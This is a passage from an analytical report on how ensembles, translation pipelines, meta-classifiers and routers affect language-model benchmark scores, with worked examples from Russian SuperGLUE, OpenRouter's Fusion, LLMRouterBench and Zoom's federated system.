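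The one model in that comparison was probably Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, because its score as the sole proposer elsewhere in the paper is also 56.7%. With WizardLM as the sole proposer, the score was 63.8%, 2.5 points better than the mixture of six. The original paper therefore already contained evidence that sampling one strong model could beat mixing several models.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, turned this into a method called Self-MoA. They sampled six answers from WizardLM and gave them to the same aggregator. Self-MoA scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mixture and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. When applied to two of the leaderboard's strongest entries, it added 1.8 and 2.6 points and took first place.

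Li and colleagues also combined three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. All 13 mixtures did worse than the code specialist alone on the code benchmark and the mathematics specialist alone on the mathematics benchmark. Self-MoA beat every mixture on all three tests, but it had the advantage of using the right specialist for each one. When the researchers merged the three tests into a single task, two of the mixtures beat Self-MoA by less than half a point.

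Chen's results suggest that much of this dispute comes from differences in the members' quality. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for answers from six different models of similar accuracy. When each ensemble combined three answers, the mixed ensemble beat the repeated model by an average of 2.7 points across 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Mixing seems to help when the members are about equally good, but the benefit is small.

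### OpenRouter's Fusion test

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one interface, and in 2026 it began selling ensembles under the name Fusion. Several models research a question with web search, a judge model lists where their answers agree, conflict or leave gaps, and a final model writes the response. OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the company Perplexity AI. Another model graded each response against about 39 criteria. Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, published these results in June 2026, to which the last column adds the lift:

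| Models on the panel | Fused score | Best underlying model | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | Fable 5, 65.3% | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | GPT-5.5, 60.0% | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | GPT-5.5, 60.0% | 7.6 |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | Opus 4.8, 58.8% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 60.3% | 4.4 |

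Opus 4.8 wrote the final response for every panel. OpenRouter has an obvious interest in these results and published no margins of error. vLLM's *Beyond One Model*, which announces a similar feature in vLLM's software, reprints the scores but notes that they are OpenRouter's.

The scores with Fable 5 cover only 93 tasks, because its content filters blocked the other seven and OpenRouter chose not to have Opus 4.8 answer them. Counting those seven as zero would lower Fable 5's own score from 65.3% to about 60.7%. OpenRouter also didn't report a test of Fable 5 fused with itself. Since Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points that way, Fable 5 might have gained its 3.7 points without GPT-5.5.

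The cost claim is hard to check. Thomas writes that the cheap panel came within 1% of Fable 5's score at 50% of the cost, but gives no prices, token counts or total bills. Opus 4.8, which is not a cheap model, wrote this panel's final responses, and it is unclear whether the 50% includes that work. The top entry must cost more than Fable 5 alone, since it also runs GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fusion often takes two to three times as long as a standard call.

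An earlier version of the post, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), gives a fairer test of a cheap system. In May, the same three models together scored 63.8%, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the final response. The best of them scored 42.0% alone, 21.8 points lower.

By June the panel's score had risen slightly, but the lift had fallen to 4.4 points because the single models scored much higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 40.6% to 60.3%, and Kimi K2.6 from 27.3% to 53.7%. The June post doesn't explain these jumps, but something in the May set-up had probably lowered both models' scores when they ran alone. If so, most of the lift in May came from single-model scores that were too low.

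### Diversity, extra samples and the aggregator

The June scores give a rough estimate of how much diversity contributed. Fusing two runs of Opus 4.8 added 6.7 points to its solo score, and replacing one of those runs with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1. Some of the 2.1 points may reflect GPT-5.5's slightly higher score. The 6.7 points come from both a second attempt at the research and the aggregator's work on the results.

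In October 2026 Kim, in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), tried to separate such effects. GPT-5.6 Luna served as the aggregator and answered each question under four conditions:

- Direct: Luna saw no other model's answer.
- Single-slot: Luna received a form with three slots, one containing a proposer's answer and two empty.
- Duplicate: the same answer filled all three slots.
- Multi-candidate: each slot held an answer from a different model.

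Kim ran this on 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires facts from several sources, with a weaker and a stronger set of proposers.

| Condition | Weaker proposers | Stronger proposers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Single-slot | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Duplicate | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Multi-candidate | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With the stronger proposers, three different answers raised Luna's accuracy by 15.5 points. Diversity accounts for 6.7 of those points (43%) if the baseline is Single-slot, but only 3.3 (21%) if it is Duplicate. Neither baseline is clearly right, because Single-slot gives the aggregator less text and Duplicate may make one answer look better supported than it is. With the weaker proposers, Luna did 5.0 points worse than alone.

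The choice of comparison mattered even more on MultiHopRAG, another benchmark of this kind. A second model appeared to add 9.3 points compared with Duplicate but only 1.0 compared with Single-slot. The merged answers scored 3.0 points lower than Luna alone, a difference small enough to be chance. A study that reported only the 9.3-point gain would make the ensemble look useful, even though it showed no improvement over Luna.

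Aggregation can also lose information. In another experiment on FRAMES, each proposer read part of the evidence and passed on only its answer. Luna scored 47.2% with these answers, 65.6% with the original evidence and 65.7% with both, so the answers added almost nothing to the evidence. Replacing Luna with a differently configured Qwen3-32B changed the measured value of the merged answers by 12.6 points, more than any estimate of diversity's contribution in these experiments.

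Kim measured even the 15.5-point gain on FRAMES against the aggregator, not the best underlying model, so it is not lift. In a separate test, the Gemini model from the stronger set scored 61.5% on FRAMES alone. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it would put the lift at about half a point. Most of the gain seems to have come from giving a weaker model the answers of stronger ones.

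## Translating the test data

In 2021 the strongest language models worked in English, and merging the answers of weaker Russian models could raise a Russian score only by a limited amount. Translation lets an entrant use English models on a Russian test. In translate-test, a program translates the test items into English and an English model answers them. In translate-train, the entrant translates English training data into Russian, trains a model on it, and uses that model to answer the original Russian items. Researchers usually compare both with zero-shot transfer, in which a multilingual model learns the task from English examples and then answers the Russian items without translation.

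### One item, step by step

Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020), in *RussianSuperGLUE*, give an example from TERRa, the task that asks whether a second text follows from a first. The first text is *Avtor posta napisal v kommentarii, chto prorvalas kanalizatsiya*, and the second is *Avtor posta napisal pro kanalizatsiyu*. The right answer is yes. With translate-test, the item goes through four steps:

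1. A translation program turns the first text into "The author of the post wrote in a comment that the sewer had burst" and the second into "The author of the post wrote about the sewer".
2. The entrant's program passes both sentences to an English entailment model. This model may have learned the task from MultiNLI, an English dataset with about 393,000 labelled pairs. TERRa has 2,616 training pairs.
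3. The model gives each possible label a probability, perhaps 0.94 for "entailment". MultiNLI has two other labels, "neutral" and "contradiction", and the program counts both as a no.
4. The program discards the English sentences and writes "yes" next to the item's number in the predictions file.

The server receives the same "yes" that it would get from a model that reads Russian.

For translate-train, the entrant translates MultiNLI's English sentence pairs into Russian and keeps their labels. The entrant then fine-tunes a Russian or multilingual model on the translated pairs and runs it on the original Russian test. This is closer to ordinary training, because the underlying model improves by learning the task from many more examples.

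Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) point out in *XNLI* that translate-train needs a separate classifier for each language, while translate-test requires translating every item before classifying it. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R, describes a version of translate-train that avoids the need for separate classifiers by training one multilingual model on the translations into all the languages together.

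### Higher scores without better Russian

Suppose an English model answers 92% of yes-or-no entailment questions correctly, and the translation preserves everything the model needs in 95% of Russian items. On the other 5% the model guesses and is right half the time:

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.899

The entry's Russian score is 89.9%. If a new English model reaches 96% on English questions, that score rises to 93.7%, even though the translation program is unchanged and the new model is no better at Russian than the old one.

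In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023), Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues ran translate-test on six multilingual benchmarks. When they replaced the English model RoBERTa with the stronger DeBERTaV3 and kept the same translation system, the average score rose from 72.9% to 76.2%. On EXAMS, a set of school exam questions in 16 languages, the score rose from 36.4% to 46.0%. Both models are English-only, so the whole gain came from English ability.

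Lift is not very informative for such an entry, because the translation program doesn't label anything and the English model would do little better than guess on the Russian text. In the invented example, the lift would be about 40 points, mostly because an English model needs English input. Comparing the entry with the best model that takes the test in Russian is more useful, and most of the experiments below include this comparison.

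### When the label survives

Translate-test works only if the right answer stays the same in English, as it usually does for entailment. To build XNLI, a test of entailment in 15 languages, Conneau and colleagues had professional translators translate 7,500 English sentence pairs, then copied the English labels to the translations. Two bilingual annotators also labeled samples of the English and French versions. They recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

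The researchers found one label that had changed in translation. In English, "upright" followed from "standing", but the Chinese translation had "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". Such cases seem to be rare. For *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference* (2017), experts translated 1,332 English pairs into Russian and three other languages, and annotators checked that the labels still held.

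Causal choices and yes-or-no questions also tend to survive translation. If party guests hide behind a sofa, a surprise party is the more likely reason in either language. A sample DaNetQA question is whether a human has been on the Moon, and its passage mentions the six Apollo landings. The answer depends on the facts in the passage, which a competent translation keeps.

Questions about word sense are much harder to translate. In a sample from RUSSE, the word *dorozhka* means a carpet runner in one sentence and is part of a phrase meaning "one for the road" in the other. The English versions don't share a word, so an English model trained to compare two uses of the same word has nothing to compare. An entrant could instead treat different English words as a sign of different meanings, but a translator might also write "path" in one sentence and "track" in the other for the same meaning.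 English can also merge meanings. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) criticises careless use of English as a go-between and shows a French word list, made this way, that puts *banque* (a financial bank) and *rive* (a riverbank) under a single sense of "bank".

Translation can invalidate a test of grammatical acceptability. *Ya vizhu koshka* is incorrect Russian, because the word for "cat" needs a different ending, *koshku*. A good translation program will probably produce "I see a cat", which the English model will classify as acceptable. A program that preserves mistakes might do better on this test than one that writes fluent English.

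An English model can get an accurately translated question wrong when the answer depends on cultural knowledge. A Russian test might ask whether four roses make a good birthday present. The answer is no, because people in Russia bring even numbers of flowers to funerals. Nothing in the translation indicates that the question is about Russia, so an English model may well answer yes. Culture affects simpler tasks too. Conneau and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged the sentiment of Arabic sentences and their English translations, and most of the differences between the judgments came from culture.

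### Tests that began in English

Three of the nine Russian SuperGLUE tasks are translations from English. Shavrina and colleagues made PARus from COPA, an English test of causal reasoning, and kept COPA's split between training and test items. Translating PARus into English therefore nearly restores the original questions, and the entrant can train an English model on COPA's training examples. If the model has already seen COPA's test items, the restored wording may also let the entry benefit from contamination.

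In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues compared methods on XCOPA, which translates COPA into other languages. Translate-test with DeBERTaV3 scored 81.3%, while the multilingual XLM-R scored 69.1% with zero-shot transfer and 67.6% with translate-train. A gap this large makes translation a plausible explanation for Golden Transformer's 23-point lead on PARus.

Golden Transformer failed on RWSD, even though that task also has an English original. If the team did translate it, pronouns may be part of the reason a method that works on PARus failed here. In the sample item about a trophy and a suitcase, both Russian nouns are masculine, so the pronoun *on* could refer to either. If one noun were feminine, the Russian pronoun would give the answer away, but English "it" would hide it. A translation program might also translate *on* as "he". The task also marks two expressions and asks whether they refer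 to the same thing, so the entrant has to find the matching words in the English sentence, which could cause further errors.

LiDiRus, the third translated task, should have been easier, because an English entailment model could have answered it once it was translated back into English. Shavrina and colleagues found that Multilingual BERT did slightly better on the English original (a correlation of 0.20) than on the Russian version (0.15). This makes it seem even more likely that the Golden Transformer team scored zero because they skipped the task.

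The entry did about as well on TERRa and DaNetQA as on PARus, although Shavrina and colleagues built TERRa and DaNetQA from Russian material. Both follow the design of English tasks, so an entrant could find plenty of English training data for them. If the team did use translation, those data may have mattered more than whether the test items were originally written in English.

### The first baselines

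In 2018, Conneau and colleagues compared translation with multilingual models, using BiLSTMs, a type of neural network common before Transformers. Translate-test gave the best result in all 14 languages other than English. On Russian it scored 67.8%, compared with 66.5% for translate-train and 65.4% for a multilingual model that read the Russian directly. The English model scored 73.7% on the English test, about six points higher than translate-test scored on Russian.

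Two years later, *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with Transformers on a wider set of tasks. In PAWS-X, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA it finds the words in a passage that answer a question. The table gives accuracy for XNLI and PAWS-X and F1 for the other three.

| Method | XNLI | PAWS-X | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDiQA |
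|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, zero-shot | 65.4 | 81.9 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| Multilingual BERT, translate-train | 74.6 | 86.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 55.1 |
| BERT-Large, translate-test | 76.8 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| XLM-R Large, zero-shot | 79.2 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 65.1 |

Translate-test beat zero-shot Multilingual BERT on every task, by 11.4 points on XNLI, although it also used a larger model, BERT-Large. XLM-R scored higher than translate-test on XNLI and PAWS-X without any translation. The question-answering scores are less comparable, because Hu and colleagues discarded some questions for translate-test and marked its answers in English.

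Translate-train raised scores on four tasks but lowered the score on TyDiQA, the only one of the five with questions written separately in each language. In the other four, at least part of the test data was translated from English, and later work showed that this can greatly affect scores.

### Translation artifacts

Models trained on English entailment data tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. In the TERRa example, *kanalizatsiya* appears in both texts. A program that translates them separately might write "sewer" in one and "drains" in the other, and a model that relies on shared words would then be less likely to predict entailment. XNLI has this problem twice, because the original translators translated the two sentences separately and translate-test translates them again.

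Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, call such side effects translation artifacts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original English MultiNLI and on a version translated into Finnish and back. With translate-test on XNLI's development set, the back-translated training data raised average accuracy from 77.7% to 82.3%, and accuracy on Russian from 79.2% to 84.4%. The test translations and the number of training examples stayed the same.

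The language of the training data mattered surprisingly little. XLM-R scored 77.9% on the English translations after training on original English, and 80.5% after training on machine-translated Finnish. Although the Finnish text was in a different language from the test data, it had the same kind of distortion from machine translation.

To test whether the gains carried over to untranslated text, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write hypotheses for 2,490 pairs in Spanish. XLM-R showed no clear benefit on this test, scoring 81.0% after training on original English and 80.8% after training on the Finnish back-translations. RoBERTa, tested on a human translation of the same pairs into English, improved from 78.7% to 80.5%.

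RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on a set of problems about opposites, but rose from 64.9% to 80.6% on another set designed to mislead models that count shared words. Its 4.6-point gain on XNLI therefore hid a 16.3-point loss on an ability that most people would consider part of understanding a language.

The same experiments change the usual explanation of translate-train. On the human-translated Spanish part of XNLI, XLM-R scored 85.5% after training on original English, 87.5% on machine-translated Spanish and 87.1% on machine-translated Finnish. Most of the gain therefore came from training on translated text rather than from training in Spanish.

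Scores also depend on who translates the test. When Hu and colleagues replaced XNLI's professional translations with machine translations of the same English items, Multilingual BERT's accuracy came out 2.4 points too high. A difference of that size between two entries could easily be due more to translation than to the models.

### Better translation and closer matching

In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues combined these lessons with a newer translation system, NLLB. With RoBERTa and the translations that came with XNLI, translate-test scored 76.8%. NLLB's translations raised this to 79.9%. They then fine-tuned NLLB to translate both sentences of a pair together, which raised the score to 83.8%. Adding back-translated training data for RoBERTa raised it to 85.9%, a total gain of 9.1 points with the same pre-trained English model.

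Replacing the official translations with NLLB's raised translate-test scores by 3.1 points but translate-train scores by only 0.2. This makes sense because a bad translation of a test item can make the entry get that item wrong, while a bad translation in the training data is only one example among hundreds of thousands.

The best method still depended on the task:

| Benchmark | XLM-R, zero-shot | XLM-R, translate-train | DeBERTaV3, translate-test |
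|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (entailment) | 80.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| PAWS-X (same meaning) | 87.1 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| MARC (stars in a product review) | 60.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| XCOPA (causal choice) | 69.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 |
| XStoryCloze (ending of a story) | 84.6 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| EXAMS (school exams) | 36.0 | 35.2 | 46.0 |

Translate-test scored much higher on questions that needed common sense or factual knowledge, because the English model was much stronger in these areas. Judging a review takes less knowledge, so the English model had little advantage and translation mainly added errors. XStoryCloze also has short, simple sentences that translate well. Science questions are harder to translate because they contain technical terms and short answer options with no context.

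Translation can lose its advantage when some labelled examples are available in the target language. In *T3L*, Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi (2023) joined a translation model to a classifier so that they could fine-tune both together. On Russian news articles, with no labelled Russian examples, this system scored 65.7%, compared with 49.5% for a multilingual model that read the Russian directly. After fine-tuning on 100 Russian examples, the multilingual model scored 80.8% and the translation system 76.1%. Russian SuperGLUE supplies training data for most of its tasks, so an entrant can't assume that translation will beat a well-trained Russian model.

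### Translating prompts for language models

Recent language models can accept a Russian question without fine-tuning, so an entrant has to decide whether to translate the prompt first. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared the options in 35 languages, with 250 examples per language for each task. Its main results come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

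Translating the whole prompt into English gave better results than leaving it in the original language for entailment in nine of eleven languages, all but Greek and Turkish, and for summarization in all ten languages tested. For questions whose answer is a phrase from a passage, the original language did better in ten of eleven languages. The Russian figures imply an F1 score of about 0.65 for the original text and 0.17 for the translation. Part of that loss probably comes from the scoring, because the program has to translate the English answer back into Russian and may use a different word or ending from the one in the passage.

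Mondshine and colleagues got their best results by translating only part of the prompt, for example the instructions but not the passage. But they picked the best of up to 24 combinations for each language using the same examples they report scores on, so some of the advantage is probably luck.

Other results are similarly mixed. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested whether models could match a claim to one that fact-checkers had already examined. Translating into English helped in most cases, but a model trained on more languages did better with the original text. When the prompt included solved examples, translation helped less, and it lowered the scores of Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 7B. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) reports that translating questions into English sometimes helped with languages that have little training data.

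By 2026 translation seemed to add little in mathematics, even for languages with few speakers. In *PluraMath*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) translated 500 problems into each of 18 languages, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, and had native speakers check them. They tested 27 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in three ways: with the problem in the target language, with an added instruction to reason in English, and with the problem translated back into its source language. For Ukrainian, Kazakh, Tatar and Chuvash, the source language was Russian, used here as the stronger language.

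Neither change helped substantially, although back-translation should have been well suited to these problems, since each had an original to return to. The models still did worse than in widely used languages. The translation system may partly explain this. Hämmerl and colleagues used NLLB, which dates from 2022, and even the newer systems that produced their first drafts sometimes damaged formulas or chose the wrong mathematical term. A better translator might have helped more.

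The models may also have less need for an outside translator. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that the written reasoning of several models was almost always in English, even when the question and answer were in another language. A model that reads a Russian problem and reasons in English already does much of what translate-test does with two models.

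Translation therefore still seems worth trying for entailment, summaries and common-sense questions when the model is weak in the language and a good translator exists. It is a poor choice when the answer must repeat the original words, and the 2026 results give little reason to use it for mathematics with a strong reasoning model. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on tasks like TERRa or PARus, so it is unclear how much an entrant could gain on those tasks today.

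### What a multilingual score measures

A company that serves Russian users has good reasons to translate. Someone who wants a news article sorted by topic needs the right label, whatever language the classifier reads. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues defend translate-test on practical grounds. It reuses strong English classifiers and translation systems that took decades to develop. It also scales well, since a company with five tasks in ten languages needs five English classifiers instead of fifty, one for each task in each language.

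Users still have to wait for the translation and accept its errors. The method can also fail badly in a language that the translation model wasn't trained on. The translation model in T3L didn't cover Greek, and the system scored 33.6% on Greek entailment, about what random guessing among three labels would give.

A translate-test score therefore fairly measures how well the whole system answers Russian questions of this type, but it is weak evidence that any one model in the system understands Russian well. That limitation may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether Russian language models are improving.

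Skorobogat and colleagues found a similar problem with single models, using three open models, each in a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. Scores on MT-AIME24, a competition mathematics test translated into many languages, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on a similar English test, but −0.09 with users' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Scores on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge with questions written in the local languages, had correlations of 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test and −0.26 with the ratings.

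These correlations are rough because they rest on only six data points, and the researchers were also promoting their own benchmark, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings. Their error analysis is more convincing. They sorted the mistakes that one of the models, Qwen3-235B, made on MT-AIME24 in 11 languages. In Russian, every mistake came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. For a model like this, a higher Russian score on MT-AIME24 would mostly reflect better mathematics, even if nobody had translated the prompt.

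## Meta-classifiers and routers: learning which model to trust

An entrant with three Russian models and an English model that receives translated input has to combine four sets of answers into one file of predictions. A majority vote counts all four equally, even if one model is right far more often than the others. A meta-classifier instead learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each model. Fenogenova and colleagues mention that the meta-classifier on the Russian SuperGLUE leaderboard weighted the models "in various tasks", which suggests that a model's weight could differ greatly between tasks.

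### Stacking

In 1992 David Wolpert, in *Stacked Generalization*, described the classic way to train a meta-classifier, known as stacking. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, set out the steps for classification tasks:

1. Split the labelled training data into equal parts, called folds. Ten is a common number.
2. Train each model on nine folds and run it on the tenth. Repeat this until every fold has been the one left out. Each training question now has an answer from every model, and no model saw that question while it was learning. These answers are the out-of-fold predictions.
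3. Make a table with one row per question. The columns hold the models' predictions and the right answer.
4. Train the meta-classifier to work out the right answer from the predictions.
5. Train each model again, this time on all ten folds.
6. Run these final models on the test items, give their predictions to the meta-classifier and submit what it returns.

With four models and ten folds, this takes 44 training runs before the meta-classifier is trained. Training each model once and using its answers to its own training questions would take much less compute, but those answers are poor evidence of which model to trust.

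Wolpert illustrates why with five examples of a function that adds three numbers, such as (1, 2, 0) with the answer 3. Suppose one model is a look-up table that stores its training examples and answers 0 to anything else, and another model has learned to add. Both get all five training examples right, so their answers give the meta-classifier no basis for choosing the one that can add. If each example is left out of training in turn and used as the test, the adding model still gets all five right, while the table gets only (0, 0, 0) right, because the answer there happens to be 0.

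A fine-tuned language model can behave partly like the look-up table. If a large model gets 99% of its training questions right but only 70% of new ones, and a smaller model gets 80% of both, a meta-classifier fitted to their answers on the training questions will favor the large model, even though the smaller one is more accurate on new questions.

Entrants can avoid cross-validation folds by fitting the meta-classifier on a validation set that the models never trained on, or by using language models that work from instructions and have not trained on the examples. Contamination would still be a problem, because a model whose training data included the examples would look more reliable than it is.

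Ting and Witten stacked three simple learning methods on ten datasets, using linear regression as the meta-classifier. On nine datasets, the stack made fewer errors than the model that did best in cross-validation, and on the tenth it matched that model. These gains were statistically significant only on the four largest datasets. Compared with whichever single method had the lowest error on each dataset, the stack's error was zero to 4.3 points lower.

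The meta-classifier had to be simple, and it needed the models' probabilities as well as their chosen answers. Three other learning methods, given the same probabilities, did worse than the model chosen by cross-validation on four to seven of the ten datasets. The same problem could arise on Russian SuperGLUE, where PARus has only 400 training examples and RCB has 438.

Stacking also avoids the worst failures of voting. On a dataset of spoken vowels, one method had an error rate of 2.6% and the other two had 22.7% and 51.0%. A majority vote of the three had an error rate of 13.0%. Stacking, which gave the best method nearly all the weight, had an error rate of 2.5%.

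### From fixed weights to routing

The simplest meta-classifier takes a weighted sum of the models' probabilities, like an averaging ensemble, but learns the weights from labelled examples. Entrants can let the weights vary in different ways.

- **Fixed weights** are the same for every question. Plain averaging is the special case in which they are all equal. Wolpert calls this "extraordinarily dumb" as a way to combine models, since it ignores everything the training data shows about them.
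- **Weights per task** let an entry rely on one model for entailment and another for word sense. In the extreme case all the weight goes to one model for each task, and the meta-classifier is just a look-up table from tasks to models.
- **Weights per item** depend on the question and the models' answers. A meta-classifier might learn to trust the English model unless the passage contains many Russian names, or unless all three Russian models confidently disagree with it.
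- **Routing** chooses a model from the question alone, before any model has answered. Only the chosen model has to run, so a router can cost far less than an ensemble.

More flexible weights need more training data. Four models need four weights if the weights are fixed, but 36 if they differ across nine tasks. If the weights differ for each question, the meta-classifier has to predict them for questions that weren't in its training data.

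### Choosing one model per task on Russian SuperGLUE

The published leaderboard shows how much even a look-up table could add. With Golden Transformer left out, the best remaining machine entry is RuGPT3XL, at 0.535. It was the strongest entry on only two tasks, PARus and RuCoS. Replacing it with a better entry on each of the other seven has this effect:

| Task | Replacement | Replacement's score | RuGPT3XL | Points added to the average |
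|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSSE | RuBERT conversational | 0.729 | 0.565 | 1.8 |
| LiDiRus | RuGPT3Large | 0.231 | 0.096 | 1.5 |
| RCB | RuBERT conversational | 0.468 | 0.360 | 1.2 |
| TERRa | RuGPT3Large | 0.654 | 0.573 | 0.9 |
| DaNetQA | MT5 Large | 0.657 | 0.590 | 0.7 |
| MuSeRC | MT5 Large | 0.694 | 0.643 | 0.6 |
| RWSD | MT5 Large | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.2 |

These replacements produce the 0.605 average compared earlier with Golden Transformer. Combining four existing models therefore raises the average by 7.0 points, with no new training and no improvement on any single task. Part of this gain doesn't reflect ability at the task, since answering "false" every time on RWSD also scores 0.669.

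We calculated this from the table that Fenogenova and colleagues published. We picked the model with the highest hidden-test score on each task, so the result is an upper bound for any method that assigns one listed model to each task. A real entrant would have to choose from validation scores, and LiDiRus has no validation data.

The choices don't have to be perfect to raise the score. An entrant who picked the second-best entry on every task would still have averaged 0.570, 3.4 points above RuGPT3XL. The models' strengths were so uneven that knowing roughly which tasks each did best would have moved an entrant up several places on the leaderboard.

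### What routers add beyond the task

Recent models show a similar pattern. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models the same 294 questions, covering seven kinds of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right, at $7.69 per run. When a table assigned the questions to models in advance, the models got 262 right for $3.33.

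Perfect selection would have added 29 questions to the best model's total. Choosing one model for each kind of task gained 21 of them, and also accounting for language gained two more. Gaining the remaining six would have required a router that chose a model for each question separately.

Lee used the same questions to choose the models and to score the result, so these figures are too optimistic. Each kind of task had only 42 questions, so some of the best model's lead over the other 13 will be luck. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this bias the "optimizer's curse" and corrects for it when estimating what perfect routing could achieve. Repeating the run with identical settings also changed 5.4% of the individual marks, so a gain of six questions in 294, or 2%, could easily be noise.

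Larger tests of trained routers point the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared five routers on 15 datasets, with 20 small models to choose from. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the averages:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
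| A correct model for each question, chosen in hindsight | 91.6% |

The best router scored 3.9 points higher than the best single model, about three-quarters of the gain a perfect look-up table would have achieved. It groups similar questions and records which model does best on each group, without training a neural network. The next-best routers scored within two points of it. The weakest, RouterDC, scored 6.7 points lower than the best single model.

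That similarity suggests that routers mostly learn to tell mathematics from code but learn little about individual questions. When three or fewer of the 20 models could answer a question, the best router picked a correct one only 24.6% of the time. In a separate test with 13 leading models, Li and colleagues found that several routers, including OpenRouter's commercial one, failed to beat the best single model.

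*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports similar results for 21 routers on five benchmarks. More training data, larger text encoders and full fine-tuning improved eight of them by only 1.24 points on average, probably because a router must predict which model will succeed before any model has tried, and some difficulties only appear during an attempt.

The gap between 71.9% and 91.6% also exaggerates what a better router could gain, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses, which no router can predict.

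### Selecting among finished patches

A selector that chooses after the models have answered has more information than one that chooses beforehand. This is especially useful in programming, where the selector can run the code. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent can write several patches for the same problem, and the selector can discard any that break the project's existing tests before choosing among the rest.

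Anthropic used this method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It ran the model several times on each problem, removed patches that failed the visible tests, and used a scoring model to rank the rest. It did not use the hidden tests used to compute the benchmark score. On the 489 problems that worked on Anthropic's systems, the score rose from 63.7% with one attempt to 70.3% with selection.

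The headline figures make the gain look larger. Anthropic's main score for a single attempt, 62.3%, counted the other 11 problems as failures, while the 70.3% left them out. About a sixth of the 8.0-point difference comes from this change in the number of problems.

All the patches came from the same model, so the score rose because of extra attempts and a way to recognise good ones. A programmer with the same tests and enough money for several attempts could use this method, so the higher score is relevant to real work, but it is less useful for comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a model that had one attempt.

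### Zoom's federated system

In December 2025 the video-call company Zoom announced the highest score yet on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields. Xuedong Huang, Zoom's chief technology officer, reported a score of 48.1%, compared with 45.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with tools (Huang, 2025, *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam*).

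In Zoom's "federated" system, several models propose and challenge answers, and a verification stage uses the whole exchange to pick the best one. Zoom's own software, the Z-scorer, selects or refines the models' outputs. The system therefore combines a meta-classifier with the judge-based synthesis used by OpenRouter's Fusion. Huang doesn't explain how Zoom trained the Z-scorer or what information it uses.

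Later that month, Huang (2025) reported 53.0% in *Zoom AI*. The tables in that post show that the earlier result used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the main models, and that the later one replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2. UC Today's *Zoom Claims AI Crown with Benchmark Victory Over OpenAI and Google* (2026) adds that the system scored 55.2% on the questions without images.

If 45.8% is a fair score for Gemini within Zoom's system, the system beat Gemini by 2.3 points at first and by 7.2 points later. Gemini is the baseline for both results because Zoom's table places GPT-5.2 below it. The 4.9-point increase came with a better model from OpenAI. Huang reasonably credits the system's ability to absorb new models, but Zoom's own methods may not have improved.

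Zoom's result on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, looks more impressive. The system scored 76.3%, which is 16.9 points above GPT-5 (59.4%), while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 56.6%. Here too the comparison is uncertain, because Zoom's system follows an elaborate research procedure and the table doesn't show how the single models were run. Google's research agent scored 66.1%, so a good procedure alone may add many points.

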